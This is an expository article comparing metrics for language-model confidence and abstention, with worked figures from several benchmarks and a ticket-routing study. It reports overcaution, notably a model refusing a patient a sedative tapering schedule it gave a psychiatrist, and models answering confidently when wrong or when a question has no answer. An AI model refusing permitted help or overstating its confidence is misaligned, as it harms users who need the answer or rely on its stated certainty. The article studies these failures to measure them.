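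After recalibration, BAS is about zero, which is what users would get by never consulting the model. The small amount left is close to the BAS from giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy. For Llama 3.3, recalibrated confidence gives a BAS of 0.024, and a constant confidence of 0.194 gives 0.020. The difference is smaller than the reported margin of error, 0.007. Confidence that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have given a BAS of 0.194.

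The comparison isn't exact. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-oss-120B, the ECE before recalibration differs by four to six percentage points from its value in the main benchmark, so their accuracy may have differed a little too. Using the test accuracy also gives the constant little advantage. An estimate of Llama 3.3's accuracy from 1,000 labelled questions would typically be off by about one percentage point, which would worsen the constant's score by about 0.0001.

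Isotonic regression could do little for Llama 3.3 because it keeps the ranking of the model's answers, and that ranking is only slightly better than random. Llama 3.3's AURC is 0.75, and random order would give about 0.81, its error rate. GPT-oss-120B had a better ranking (0.77, against 0.88 for random order), but the mapping learned from one half of the questions did not fit the other half well. Its ECE stayed at 6%, which is large for a model that is right 12% of the time.

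With a constant confidence of 0.194, users whose threshold is higher abstain on every question. The small gain of 0.020 therefore goes entirely to users with L below 0.24, who lose less than a quarter as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a correct one.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the recalibration of GPT-oss-120B with fewer labelled questions. BAS was about 0 with either 1,000 or 50 questions, then fell to −0.016 with 25 and −0.072 with 10. They conclude that 50 to 100 examples are enough for a nearly optimal BAS. The results better support the more modest conclusion that 50 examples are enough to avoid a clearly negative BAS, since the optimum for this model is 0.12 and an evaluator can reach 0 with no examples by setting every confidence to 0.

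Recalibration is still useful, because trusting Llama 3.3's original confidence scores would have led to heavy losses, while trusting the recalibrated ones leads to none on average. But a developer who saw only that ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5% could easily and mistakenly believe that the scores had become informative.

### The same comparison with newer models

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) applied BAS to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. A second model read the record of each run and estimated the probability that the agent had succeeded.

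When simply asked for this probability, GPT-5.6 Sol had a BAS of −0.04 on software repairs, −2.48 on office workflows and −2.17 on long tasks that require special skills. Severe overconfidence therefore extends beyond the models of 2024 and 2025.

King and colleagues' method breaks the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, gets a confidence score for each and multiplies the scores. With the open model Qwen-3.8 27B, it had the best BAS in each case, at 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14. By the formula above, a constant confidence equal to the agents' average success rate (73.3%, 39.2% and 48.9%) would have scored slightly higher, at 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15.

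The method needs no labelled runs, whereas someone has to check a sample of runs to learn the average success rate. A company with a new agent and no record of its results might therefore prefer the method. Once the company has checked a few hundred runs, that average would serve these users about as well.

### How far to trust the number

The BAS for a wrong answer falls towards minus infinity as the stated confidence s approaches 1, and models often state a confidence of exactly 100%. Wu and colleagues therefore treat any confidence above 0.9999 as 0.9999, so a wrong answer can't score below −8.21.

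Some results depend heavily on this cap. Phi-4's BAS on AIME was −6.52. A model with the same 15% accuracy that claimed certainty every time would score −6.83, so Phi-4 must have claimed certainty on nearly every question. The always-certain model would score −2.92 with a cap of 0.99 and −10.7 with a cap of 0.999999.

Results from different papers may not be comparable for the same reason. King and colleagues say they use the cap of 0.9999. One of their baselines asks a model ten times whether the agent succeeded and takes the share of "true" replies as the confidence. Its average BAS is −13.72 on office workflows and −13.87 on the long tasks, but with that cap the average could not fall below −8.21, even if every run had failed.

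Capping confidence at 0.9999 is equivalent to assuming that users with a penalty above 9,999 always abstain. An evaluator who expects no penalty above 99 could set the cap at 0.99 and give that expectation as the reason.

The equal weighting of thresholds is also questionable. Like the Brier score, it places only 1% of users above L = 99, but in the penalty game those users can lose so much that they dominate the average. When a model claims certainty and is wrong, these users account for 4.6 of the 8.2 points lost. A BAS of −3 is therefore a poor guide to what happens to someone with L = 3.

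Wu and colleagues tried two other weightings, 2t and 3t², on DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 and GPT-4o. The order of the three models stayed the same on every test, although GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61. Both weightings put even more weight on high thresholds, so this doesn't show whether the order would hold for moderate penalties. With equal weights, the comparison gives GPT-4o a BAS of −1.11 on SimpleQA, while the main benchmark gives −1.30, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences.

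The AIME results are the least certain. The test has only 60 questions, so one wrong answer at the cap lowers the average by 0.15 compared with a correct one. Grok 3 Mini's score of 0.48 has a margin of error of 0.44, which is too large to tell whether its confidence is more useful than that of GPT-oss-120B, which scored 0.57.

BAS ranks models much as log loss does. Wu and colleagues found the two highly correlated across models and tests, because both depend mostly on ln(1 − s) for confident errors. They also construct cases where the two metrics differ. In one, two models each give one correct answer and one wrong one. The first model states a confidence of 0.999 for each answer, and the second states 0.001. The two models have the same log loss and Brier score, but BAS is −2.45 for the first and about 0 for the second. Real models are rarely so underconfident, so such cases hardly affect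 the benchmark.

In practice, BAS is better than log loss for comparing models because it also gives credit for correct answers. In an earlier example, one model was always wrong and always stated 0.1, and another was right 90% of the time and stated 0.9. Their BAS values are about −0.005 and 0.67, but log loss and the Brier score, applied to their stated confidence, both rank the first model higher. The fixed zero point also helps, because a negative BAS means that abstaining on every question would have been better.

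### The same metric from rejection costs

In May 2026, a month after the BAS paper appeared, Estienne and colleagues published ECUASₙ (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems), a family of metrics that includes BAS in another form.

They start from Chow's costs, in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs γ = 1 − t. If γ is fixed at 0.1, a wrong answer costs 1 whether its confidence was 0.91 or 0.9999, although the second figure would mislead many more users if γ were lower. Estienne and colleagues therefore average over γ, with a weight proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. For questions with a very large number of possible answers, this gives the following costs, where lower is better:

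| n | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − s | 1 − s − ln(1 − s) |
| above 0 | (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹ | (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹ + [(n + 1)/n] × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] |

Both entries for n = 0 equal 1 minus the BAS of the same answer, so ECUAS₀ and BAS always rank systems in the same order. For n = 1, the metric is the sum of the Brier score and the error rate. As n grows, the metric gives more weight to users who lose a lot from rejection, and by n = 128 it is almost the same as the error rate.

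Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. The choice of n can change which system scores better. On CIFAR-10 without recalibration, ResNet-20 beat VGG19 at n = 0 (0.237 against 0.312) but lost at n = 1 (0.141 against 0.127). These scores are divided by the score of a system that uses only the base rates, and lower is better. VGG19 made fewer errors than ResNet-20 but was more overconfident.

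The experiments also show what AURC misses. They compared several kinds of confidence on 455 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stated confidence and the probability of the answer's tokens had nearly the same AURC, 0.024 and 0.025, but their costs on ECUAS₀ were 0.462 and 0.272.

The next table converts the ECUAS₀ results to BAS and adds the constant-confidence baseline, again by calculation. One method prompts the model to say whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "True".

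| Model | Constant | Token probability | Probability of "True" | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

For every model, at least one kind of score was worth more than the average accuracy, by up to 0.15. So the near-zero result on SimpleQA isn't a limit on uncertainty scores in general. Stated confidence fell short of the constant for all four models, and by a wide margin for Qwen3.5 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The baseline uses the answers behind the token probabilities. The models gave slightly different answers when they had to state a confidence, for which the baseline would be 0.01 to 0.02 higher.)

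Estienne and colleagues checked the answers by hand because automatic grading was often wrong. Grading errors can change BAS a lot because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For Ministral 3 8B, the probability of "True" had the lowest BAS of the three methods with automatic grading (0.20) but the highest with human grading (0.57). If a grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in a hundred, and the model was certain of it, BAS falls by 0.09. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade SimpleQA and found that it agreed with people on all 200 answers they checked, but 200 answers are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%.

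Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not suit someone who sets the cut-off from labelled data and doesn't need the scores to be probabilities.

### Scoring a model's whole set of beliefs

BAS and ECUAS use only the confidence in the answer that the model gave. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects to scoring only that answer, because it matters where the remaining probability goes. A model that puts 40% on the right option and most of the rest on wrong ones is in a different state from one that puts 40% on the right option and 39% on "I don't know". Burns's Distributional Correctness Score, for multiple-choice questions with an added "I don't know" option, is

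(a × P(correct) − b × P(wrong)) × (1 − P(don't know)),

where a and b set the reward and the penalty. With both at 1, the first model in this example scores −0.19 and the second scores 0.12.

For a model that puts all its probability on one option, the threshold for answering is the usual t, with L = b/a.

But the score doesn't reward honest probabilities. Suppose a model believes its best option has probability p of being correct. If it puts probability k on "I don't know" and the rest on that option, its expected score with a = b = 1 is (2p − 1)(1 − k)². The model maximizes this by claiming certainty (k = 0) when p is above 0.5 and by putting everything on "I don't know" (k = 1) when p is below 0.5. With two options and p = 0.7, an honest report of 70% and 30% scores 0.16 on average, while putting 100% on the likelier option scores 0.40.

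Burns states that the score is intentionally not a proper scoring rule. Burns argues that a factual question has one right answer, not a frequency, so a test should reward trustworthy behaviour instead of calibrated probabilities. This is a reasonable way to score a single decision to answer or abstain. It is less suitable when users have different thresholds, because a model that followed these incentives would report only 0 or 100%, and users would have no intermediate confidence to compare with their own t.

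Burns tested six small models, most with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, every model had a negative score. The best score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which it was 67.8% accurate. Burns takes the negative scores as a sign that the models have a significant tendency to hallucinate.

The number of options explains part of this pattern. A model that spreads its probability equally over all the options and "I don't know" scores 0 with two options, −0.32 with four and −0.66 with ten. The actual scores were between 0 and 0.03 on PIQA, which has two options, and between −0.35 and −0.62 on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. A low score can therefore come from a model that spreads its probability over many wrong options, as well as from one that is confidently wrong.

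## Giving each error its own cost

BAS and ECUAS let the penalty differ between users but not between questions, and AA-Omniscience fixes it at 1 for everyone. Yet the same person can lose far more from a wrong drug dose than from a wrong answer to an algebra exercise. Kalai and colleagues expected that giving each question its own penalty would be difficult, but *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does so for 15,000 questions.

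Half of these questions come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and programming, and have answers that an evaluator can check. The other half have no definite answer because they leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. One question asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman whose hands tremble, but gives no diagnosis or medical history. This second half comes from an earlier collection, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

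Each response has one of four outcomes. L_i is the cost of a wrong answer to question i, and C_R is the cost of a needless refusal.

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | −L_i | −L_i |
| Refusal | −C_R | +1 |

### The price of a needless refusal

In the penalty game, abstaining always earns 0. Here, abstaining on a sound question has a cost, C_R, because the user still needs an answer and may use up the limited capacity of customer support or another system to get it.

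If a question has an answer, answering it earns p − (1 − p)L_i on average and refusing earns −C_R. Answering is therefore at least as good when p(1 + L_i) ≥ L_i − C_R, or

p ≥ (L_i − C_R)/(1 + L_i).

With C_R = 0, this is the usual threshold t. Each unit of C_R lowers the threshold by 1/(1 + L_i). Lei and colleagues use C_R = 2 for their main results.

| L_i | Threshold, C_R = 0 | Threshold, C_R = 2 | Equivalent penalty L, C_R = 2 |
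|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 6 |

The last column converts each error cost to the equivalent penalty in the penalty game. Compared with refusing, a correct answer gains 1 + C_R and a wrong one loses L_i − C_R, so an error cost of 20 has the same effect as a penalty of 6.

The median L_i in the benchmark is also 2. So for half of the questions, a model with full confidence that an answer exists should give its best guess, however low its confidence in that guess.

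But a model often doesn't know whether a question has an answer. Let q be the probability that it does, and p the probability that the model's answer is correct if it does. Refusing now earns (1 − q) − qC_R on average, and the threshold for p becomes 1/q − (1 + C_R)/(1 + L_i). At L_i = 10 and C_R = 2, a 10% chance that the question has no answer raises the threshold from 0.73 to 0.84. At q = 0.5, the benchmark's mix, answering a question with the median L_i is no better than refusing, even when p is 1.

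### How 15,000 questions got their costs

Judgments of risk depend heavily on what people compare, so Lei and colleagues collected comparisons instead of asking for a cost in points. In best-worst scaling, a judge looks at four items and picks the ones with the most and least serious consequences. These two choices determine the order within five of the six possible pairs.

The judges were language models, which had to assume that an ordinary adult relies on a definite but wrong answer. They compared 18,750 sets of four questions, and each question appeared in five sets on average. Two models judged each set. A third joined if they disagreed, and two more joined if there was still no majority.

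A Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into a scale, then gives each question a worth. The ratio of two questions' worths is the estimated odds that a judge would call the first more serious than the second. Lei and colleagues scaled the worths so that the median cost is 2, citing research that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. The costs run from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1. The cost is 14.6 for the question about the trembling hands, 4.8 for one about the legal definition of hearsay, and 1.1 for one about what two cocktails have in common.

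These ratios measure how consistently judges rank one error above another, not how much more harm it does. Nearly every judge would rank a fatal overdose as worse than either a broken wrist or a bruise, so the odds could be similar in both cases even though the differences in harm are not. The threshold rule, however, treats L_i as an amount of harm.

To check the costs, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of choice on a sample of 1,500 questions. The Spearman correlation between their ranking and the models' ranking was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Lei and colleagues also shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source 9,999 times, and no shuffle gave a correlation as high, so the agreement doesn't come only from ranking medicine above algebra. But a rank correlation tests only the order of the costs, so it can't confirm that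 an error with a cost of 20 is ten times as bad as one with a cost of 2.

Six of the seven judges are also among the twenty models in the main comparison. This overlap doesn't seem to have decided the result, since no Gemini model was a judge and Gemini models took the top three places.

### UtilityAUC

The benchmark's main metric, UtilityAUC, uses a ranking of the responses, as AURC does. The evaluator sorts a model's responses by a score such as confidence, keeps those with the highest scores and replaces the rest with refusals. Averaging the utility over every possible share of responses kept, from none to all, gives an area A. The final step rescales it:

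UtilityAUC = (A − A_min)/(A_max − A_min).

A_max is the area when every question has its best possible outcome and the largest gains are ranked first. A_min is the area when every question has its worst possible outcome and the largest losses are ranked first. If a model makes two errors, it gets a lower UtilityAUC when it ranks the one with the larger loss higher, but its accuracy and AURC are the same in either order.

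The main comparison makes little use of this feature. Many of the models don't reveal their token probabilities, and asking for a confidence can change the answers, so Lei and colleagues gave every answer a score of 1 and every refusal a score of 0. If a is the share of questions answered, U the model's average utility and U₀ the average utility of refusing everything, the area becomes

A = U₀ + (1 − a/2)(U − U₀).

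This formula doesn't depend on how confident the model was in one answer compared with another. Also, if two models have the same average utility and both do better than refusing everything, the one that answers fewer questions gets the higher UtilityAUC.

### Twenty models

All twenty models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The prompt told them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. The table shows eight of the models.

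| Model | UtilityAUC | Correct, questions with an answer | Refused, questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | 71.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.773 | 67.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 60.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.668 | 66.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 59.8% | 59.5% |

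GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of all twenty on questions with an answer, but its UtilityAUC was well below that of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Lei and colleagues attribute this to Sol's greater tendency to answer, which helps in fields where errors carry a small penalty but hurts more where the penalty is large.

The published rates show where most of the difference comes from. The next table converts them to outcomes per hundred questions and also gives the total points if every error had the benchmark's mean cost of 5.1.

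| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.5 | 30.9 | 0 |
| Wrong answers, question has an answer | 11.2 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Needless refusals | 1.3 | 11.3 | 50 |
| Answers to questions without one | 18.8 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Justified refusals | 31.2 | 45.9 | 50 |
| Total points | −87 | −7 | −50 |

Sol scores about 9 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the questions with an answer, but about 90 points lower on the others, because it answered 18.8 questions that it should have refused. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the choice to make half of the questions unanswerable. At the same cost per error, Sol would score higher overall if fewer than about 9% of questions had no answer, which may well be true of the questions a company's customers ask.

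Sol does better than refusing everything only if its errors cost less than about 3.9 on average. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the limit is about 8.8. The UtilityAUC of refusing everything is between 0.75 and 0.8, by a rough calculation from the published cost figures. The three Gemini models are above that range and ten of the twenty models are below it, so a UtilityAUC of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

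### More reasoning, more answers

Lei and colleagues also switched on reasoning for four models. Accuracy on questions with an answer rose by 7 to 18 percentage points, but the share of justified refusals fell by 9 to 24 points. UtilityAUC changed by between −0.057 and +0.033. GPT-5.6 Luna got its whole gain from the lowest reasoning level. MiMo V2.5 had the largest drop in UtilityAUC, from 0.748 to 0.691, even though its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 73.7%.

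Kirichenko and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2025, when training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain, which more knowledge would not fix.

The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than reasoning did. With no added instruction, four models answered more than 70% of all questions. Telling them to answer only when confident raised UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13. Telling them to first weigh the real-world consequences of an error worked even better for DeepSeek V4 Flash but less well for the other three, two of which gained almost nothing over no instruction. So most of these models don't seem to adjust their caution well when they have to judge the stakes themselves.

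### Graded confidence

Lei and colleagues tested graded scores on a subset of 3,000 questions, keeping the responses fixed and changing only how they were ranked. Ranking by stated confidence instead of the yes-or-no score raised UtilityAUC by 0.056 to 0.065, and by 0.029 to 0.043 when the prompt also invited refusals. The gain is probably smaller with refusals because they already remove some doubtful answers.

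Token probabilities, which were available only for two small open models, added 0.011 to 0.030. When the prompt also asked for a confidence figure, the probabilities added 0.039 to 0.068. Asking the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed added almost nothing or made the ranking worse.

None of these scores accounts for the cost of an error, but the best ranking does, because it orders answers by their expected value, p − (1 − p)L_i. An answer with p = 0.95 and L_i = 20 has an expected value of −0.05, so it should rank below one with p = 0.7 and L_i = 1, which has an expected value of 0.4. A developer who knows the costs could calculate this from a calibrated confidence without asking the model to judge the stakes.

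### When refusing does harm

The ranking of the twenty models barely changed for C_R between 0.5 and 4. It shifted more clearly at 8 and above, and substantially at 16 and above, in favour of models that seldom refuse. Gemini 3.6 Flash needlessly refuses ten more questions per hundred than Sol, so it loses ten more points than Sol for each extra unit of C_R. With errors at the mean cost, Sol overtakes it in total points at a C_R of about 10.

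A single C_R also makes every needless refusal equally bad. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, objects to benchmarks that treat refusing to tell a joke like refusing to triage a patient. In one of its 60 medical scenarios, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies, but gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked. Gringras scores the harm of what a reply leaves out and multiplies it by an urgency weight from 1 to 4. The scenarios deliberately set caution against helpfulness, so they don't show how often such refusals happen in ordinary use.

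Refusals can also harm patients in less urgent cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems tested. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions.

In medicine, L_i and the cost of refusing can both be high. For a question with L_i = 20, raising the refusal cost from 2 to 15 lowers the threshold from 0.86 to 0.24. UtilityBench raises only L_i for such questions, so it may set the highest thresholds where refusing is also dangerous.

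Language-model judges could estimate a refusal cost for each question, but they may need a different kind of instruction. In Gringras's study, one model followed a detailed review protocol written by a physician, and a second used a simpler scoring guide. The second found no harm from omission in 87% of the replies where the first found some. Two physicians who used the simpler guide agreed with the second model at least about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras therefore attributes the difference to the guide, which limits the harm score of any refusal that directs the user to practical help. Agreement between people and models, like the 0.71 for UtilityBench, can't reveal a fault in the question they both answered.

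### Answers that are partly right

UtilityBench counts an answer as right or wrong, which doesn't suit a translation or a summary. In *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, Wang and Holmes (2024) define utility as the similarity between the model's answer and a true one. Any similarity measure will do, as long as it reflects what the user cares about.

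Because the true answer is unknown, the method samples several answers to the same prompt from the model and treats each as a possible truth. It then picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to these samples. The expected loss of this candidate is the Bayes risk, which serves as the uncertainty score. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the method picks the most common answer, and the Bayes risk is the share of samples that differ from it in meaning.

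*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) applies this to questions with several right answers, such as which oceans border the USA. It treats each response as a set and counts the items that are missing or wrongly included. Suppose half of the samples are "Pacific and Atlantic" and the other half are "Pacific". Every sample includes the Pacific and half include the Atlantic, so the Bayes risk is 0.5. If the second half are "Indian" instead, each of the three oceans appears in only half of the samples, and the risk is 1.5. A score that counts only exact agreement would be 0.5 in both cases.

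When wrongly including an item is as bad as missing one, the best response includes every item that appears in at least half of the samples. This cut-off is the threshold t for L = 1, applied to each item separately. If a wrong item were nine times as bad as a missing one, the best response would include only items with a probability of at least 0.9. If the samples are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian" in equal numbers, each item appears in only a third of them, so the best response under L = 1 is the empty set. The loss function therefore leads to abstention without a separate rule.

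Tomov and colleagues tested four open models on five kinds of output, including translations and summaries. The Bayes risk predicted output quality better than the other uncertainty scores on four of the five, and was competitive with them on the fifth, questions with a single answer.

Wang and Holmes also extend calibration to answers that are partly right. A model is calibrated if its average expected loss matches its average actual loss, and the gap between the two generalizes ECE. In translations from English into Tamil and Kurdish, this gap averaged 0.30 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and at most about 0.10 for two GPT-4o models. These three models are now old, but the same test would work on current models.

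The choice of similarity measure matters as much here as the choice of L does elsewhere. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) compares several measures within one scoring method for the small model Mistral 7B. On French-to-English translation, AlignScore gave a ranking quality of 0.45 and a cross-encoder gave 0.71, where higher is better. On news summaries, AlignScore did slightly better than the cross-encoder, with 0.39 against 0.37.

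Similarity can also be a poor guide to harm. Wang and Holmes score translations with chrF, which compares short runs of characters and would rate "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as very similar. To reflect the danger, the utility has to include the cost of each part of an answer. For *First, do NOHARM*, three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible medical actions for the harm of taking it wrongly or leaving it out. That took 12,747 ratings for 100 cases.

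## Deciding which cases go to a person

UtilityBench assigns one fixed cost to every needless refusal. When a refusal passes the case to a person, the cost has two parts: the person's time and the person's own mistakes. Let R be the cost of the person's time, E the cost of a wrong decision and h the probability that the person gets the case right. Accepting the machine's answer costs (1 − p)E on average, and referring the case costs R + (1 − h)E. Referral is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)E > R + (1 − h)E, which simplifies to

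p < h − R/E.

If the person is never wrong, the cut-off is 1 − R/E, which is Chow's rule again. With Gupta's costs for support tickets (R = 1 and E = 5), it is 0.8. If the person is right 90% of the time, the cut-off falls to 0.7, and at 70% it falls to 0.5. The relevant h is the person's accuracy on the cases that reach them, and those cases may be harder than average.

### When some errors cost more than others

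So far, every wrong answer to a question has had the same cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) instead assigns a cost to each combination of predicted and true label. The best choice is the label with the lowest expected cost, which isn't always the most likely one. Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, and a $100 payment if it is above about 15%.

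Adding the option of asking a person also changes the cut-offs. Suppose a support ticket is about either a forgotten password or a stolen account. Sending a stolen account to the password queue costs 10, sending a forgotten password to the security team costs 2, and asking a person, who is always right, costs 1.

| Chance of a stolen account | Password queue | Security team | Person | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
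| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Password queue |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 | Person |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1 | Person |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 1 | Security team |

If the chance of a stolen account is 30% and nobody is available to review the ticket, it should go to the security team, even though a forgotten password is more than twice as likely. When a person is available, the software should be at least 90% confident of a forgotten password before it uses the password queue, but only 50% confident of a stolen account before it sends the ticket to the security team. A single cut-off of 0.8 would get two of the four rows wrong, sending the ticket in the second row to the password queue and the one in the last row to a person.

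With more than two labels, one confidence figure isn't enough to apply this rule. If a model is 70% sure of its answer, the other 30% could be on labels that would make that answer a harmless mistake or a very serious one.

Elkan also warns that every cost must be measured from the same baseline. Gupta's cost of 5 for a wrong route includes the sorting that a person still has to do afterwards. A company that left out this sorting and counted only the delay and rework would set its cut-off too low.

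### Routing support tickets

Gupta tested the simpler version, with one cost for all wrong routes, on a public set of 47,837 tickets in eight categories, such as hardware, access and purchasing. Gupta trained four classifiers on 33,486 of the tickets. Three use word counts, and the fourth is a fine-tuned version of DistilBERT, a small language model. Gupta used another 4,784 tickets to choose each classifier's cut-off and the remaining 9,567 to test it. The unit of cost is one ticket sorted by a person, so sending every ticket to a person costs 1 per ticket.

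| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Cut-off | Cost, routing everything | Cost with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 87.7% | 0.041 | 0.90 | 0.615 | 0.396 |
| Support vector machine | 86.3% | 0.046 | 0.70 | 0.687 | 0.434 |
| Logistic regression | 84.7% | 0.107 | 0.60 | 0.763 | 0.472 |
| Random forest | 81.8% | 0.182 | 0.60 | 0.910 | 0.571 |

Each classifier with a cut-off cost 35% to 38% less than routing every ticket automatically and 43% to 60% less than sending every ticket to people. Logistic regression routed 70.5% of the tickets with 95% accuracy and cut the share of all tickets routed wrongly from 15.3% to 3.5%.

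The model's best cut-off was 0.60, rather than the 0.8 that the costs imply, because its scores were too low. In the published results, tickets with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 went to the right queue about 85% of the time, and those between 0.5 and 0.6 about 73% of the time. A score of 0.60 therefore corresponded to a roughly 0.8 probability of choosing the right queue. Using 0.80 as the cut-off would have raised the cost from 0.472 to 0.556.

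The language models did much worse. Gupta asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, all now old, to label 1,000 of the test tickets, with and without examples in the prompt. The best of these eight set-ups, Haiku with examples, got 47.7% right, while DistilBERT got 87.9% right on the same tickets. This isn't a fair test of the language models' ability, because the prompts included at most 24 examples and didn't explain vague categories such as "Miscellaneous".

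After recalibration, seven of the eight set-ups never reached a confidence of 0.8, so all their tickets went to a person. The eighth, Haiku with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly, which lowered its cost from 1 to 0.981.

### The best-calibrated score was not always the cheapest

The trained classifiers rank in the same order by ECE, by accuracy and by cost. Accuracy is more likely than calibration to explain the order by cost, because each classifier had its own cut-off, which corrects for much of the miscalibration.

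Among the language models, good calibration did not guarantee savings. After recalibration, Llama 3 8B with examples had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.014, but it was right only 25.5% of the time and routed nothing. Haiku with examples had an ECE of 0.035, worse than five of the other seven set-ups, but was the only one to save anything.

Gupta also measured agreement, the share of the eight set-ups that chose the same label. Agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did for seven of the eight, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.77. Its ECE was 0.21 to 0.31, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 for recalibrated stated confidence. Recalibration could reduce that error, so agreement looks like the better starting point because it ranks answers better. But Gupta didn't use it to decide which tickets to refer, so its effect on cost is unknown.

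Adding logistic regression to the vote raised the AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.84. But a company with that classifier could use it alone, since it is far more accurate than any of the language models in the vote.

### When referral stops paying

The costs of 1 and 5 are illustrative, so Gupta repeated the test for logistic regression with 16 combinations of costs. The result depends only on the ratio E/R, the cost of a wrong route divided by the cost of a person's time. The table shows the saving over the cheaper of two simple policies, routing everything or referring everything.

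| E/R | Saving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.3 | −0.2% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 2.5 | 8.5% |
| 3.3 | 20.6% |
| 5 | 36.9% |
| 6.7 | 47.4% |
| 10 | 41.4% |
| 20 | 31.6% |
| 40 | 25.2% |

(The saving at a ratio of 5 differs slightly from the earlier 38.1% because Gupta used a finer grid of cut-offs here.)

Selective referral saves no money when a wrong route costs less than about twice as much as a person's time. The saving is largest when a wrong route costs about 6.5 times as much. At that ratio, referring every ticket costs the same as referring none, because the classifier is wrong on 15.3% of tickets. At higher ratios, the policy sends more tickets to people and approaches referring all of them.

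A model with uninformative scores has no such range. GPT-4o-mini gave every case the same score and was 45.9% accurate, so the only options are to route every case to a person or none. Routing every case is cheaper only when E/R is below about 1.85.

All these savings hold only if the people who sort the tickets never make mistakes. If they misroute 10% of the referred tickets, at a cost of 5 each, a referral costs 1.5 instead of 1. The ratio is then 3.3, and the saving calculated from Gupta's table falls from 36.9% to 20.6%. If they misroute 20%, it falls to 8.5%.

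### A simulated reviewer and real radiologists

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, report a similar gain in medicine. Their model sorts doctors' notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as spinal or hip disorders. A note goes to a reviewer if the model's confidence is below 0.60, the symptoms don't support the chosen category, or the text has language problems such as an unexpected script.

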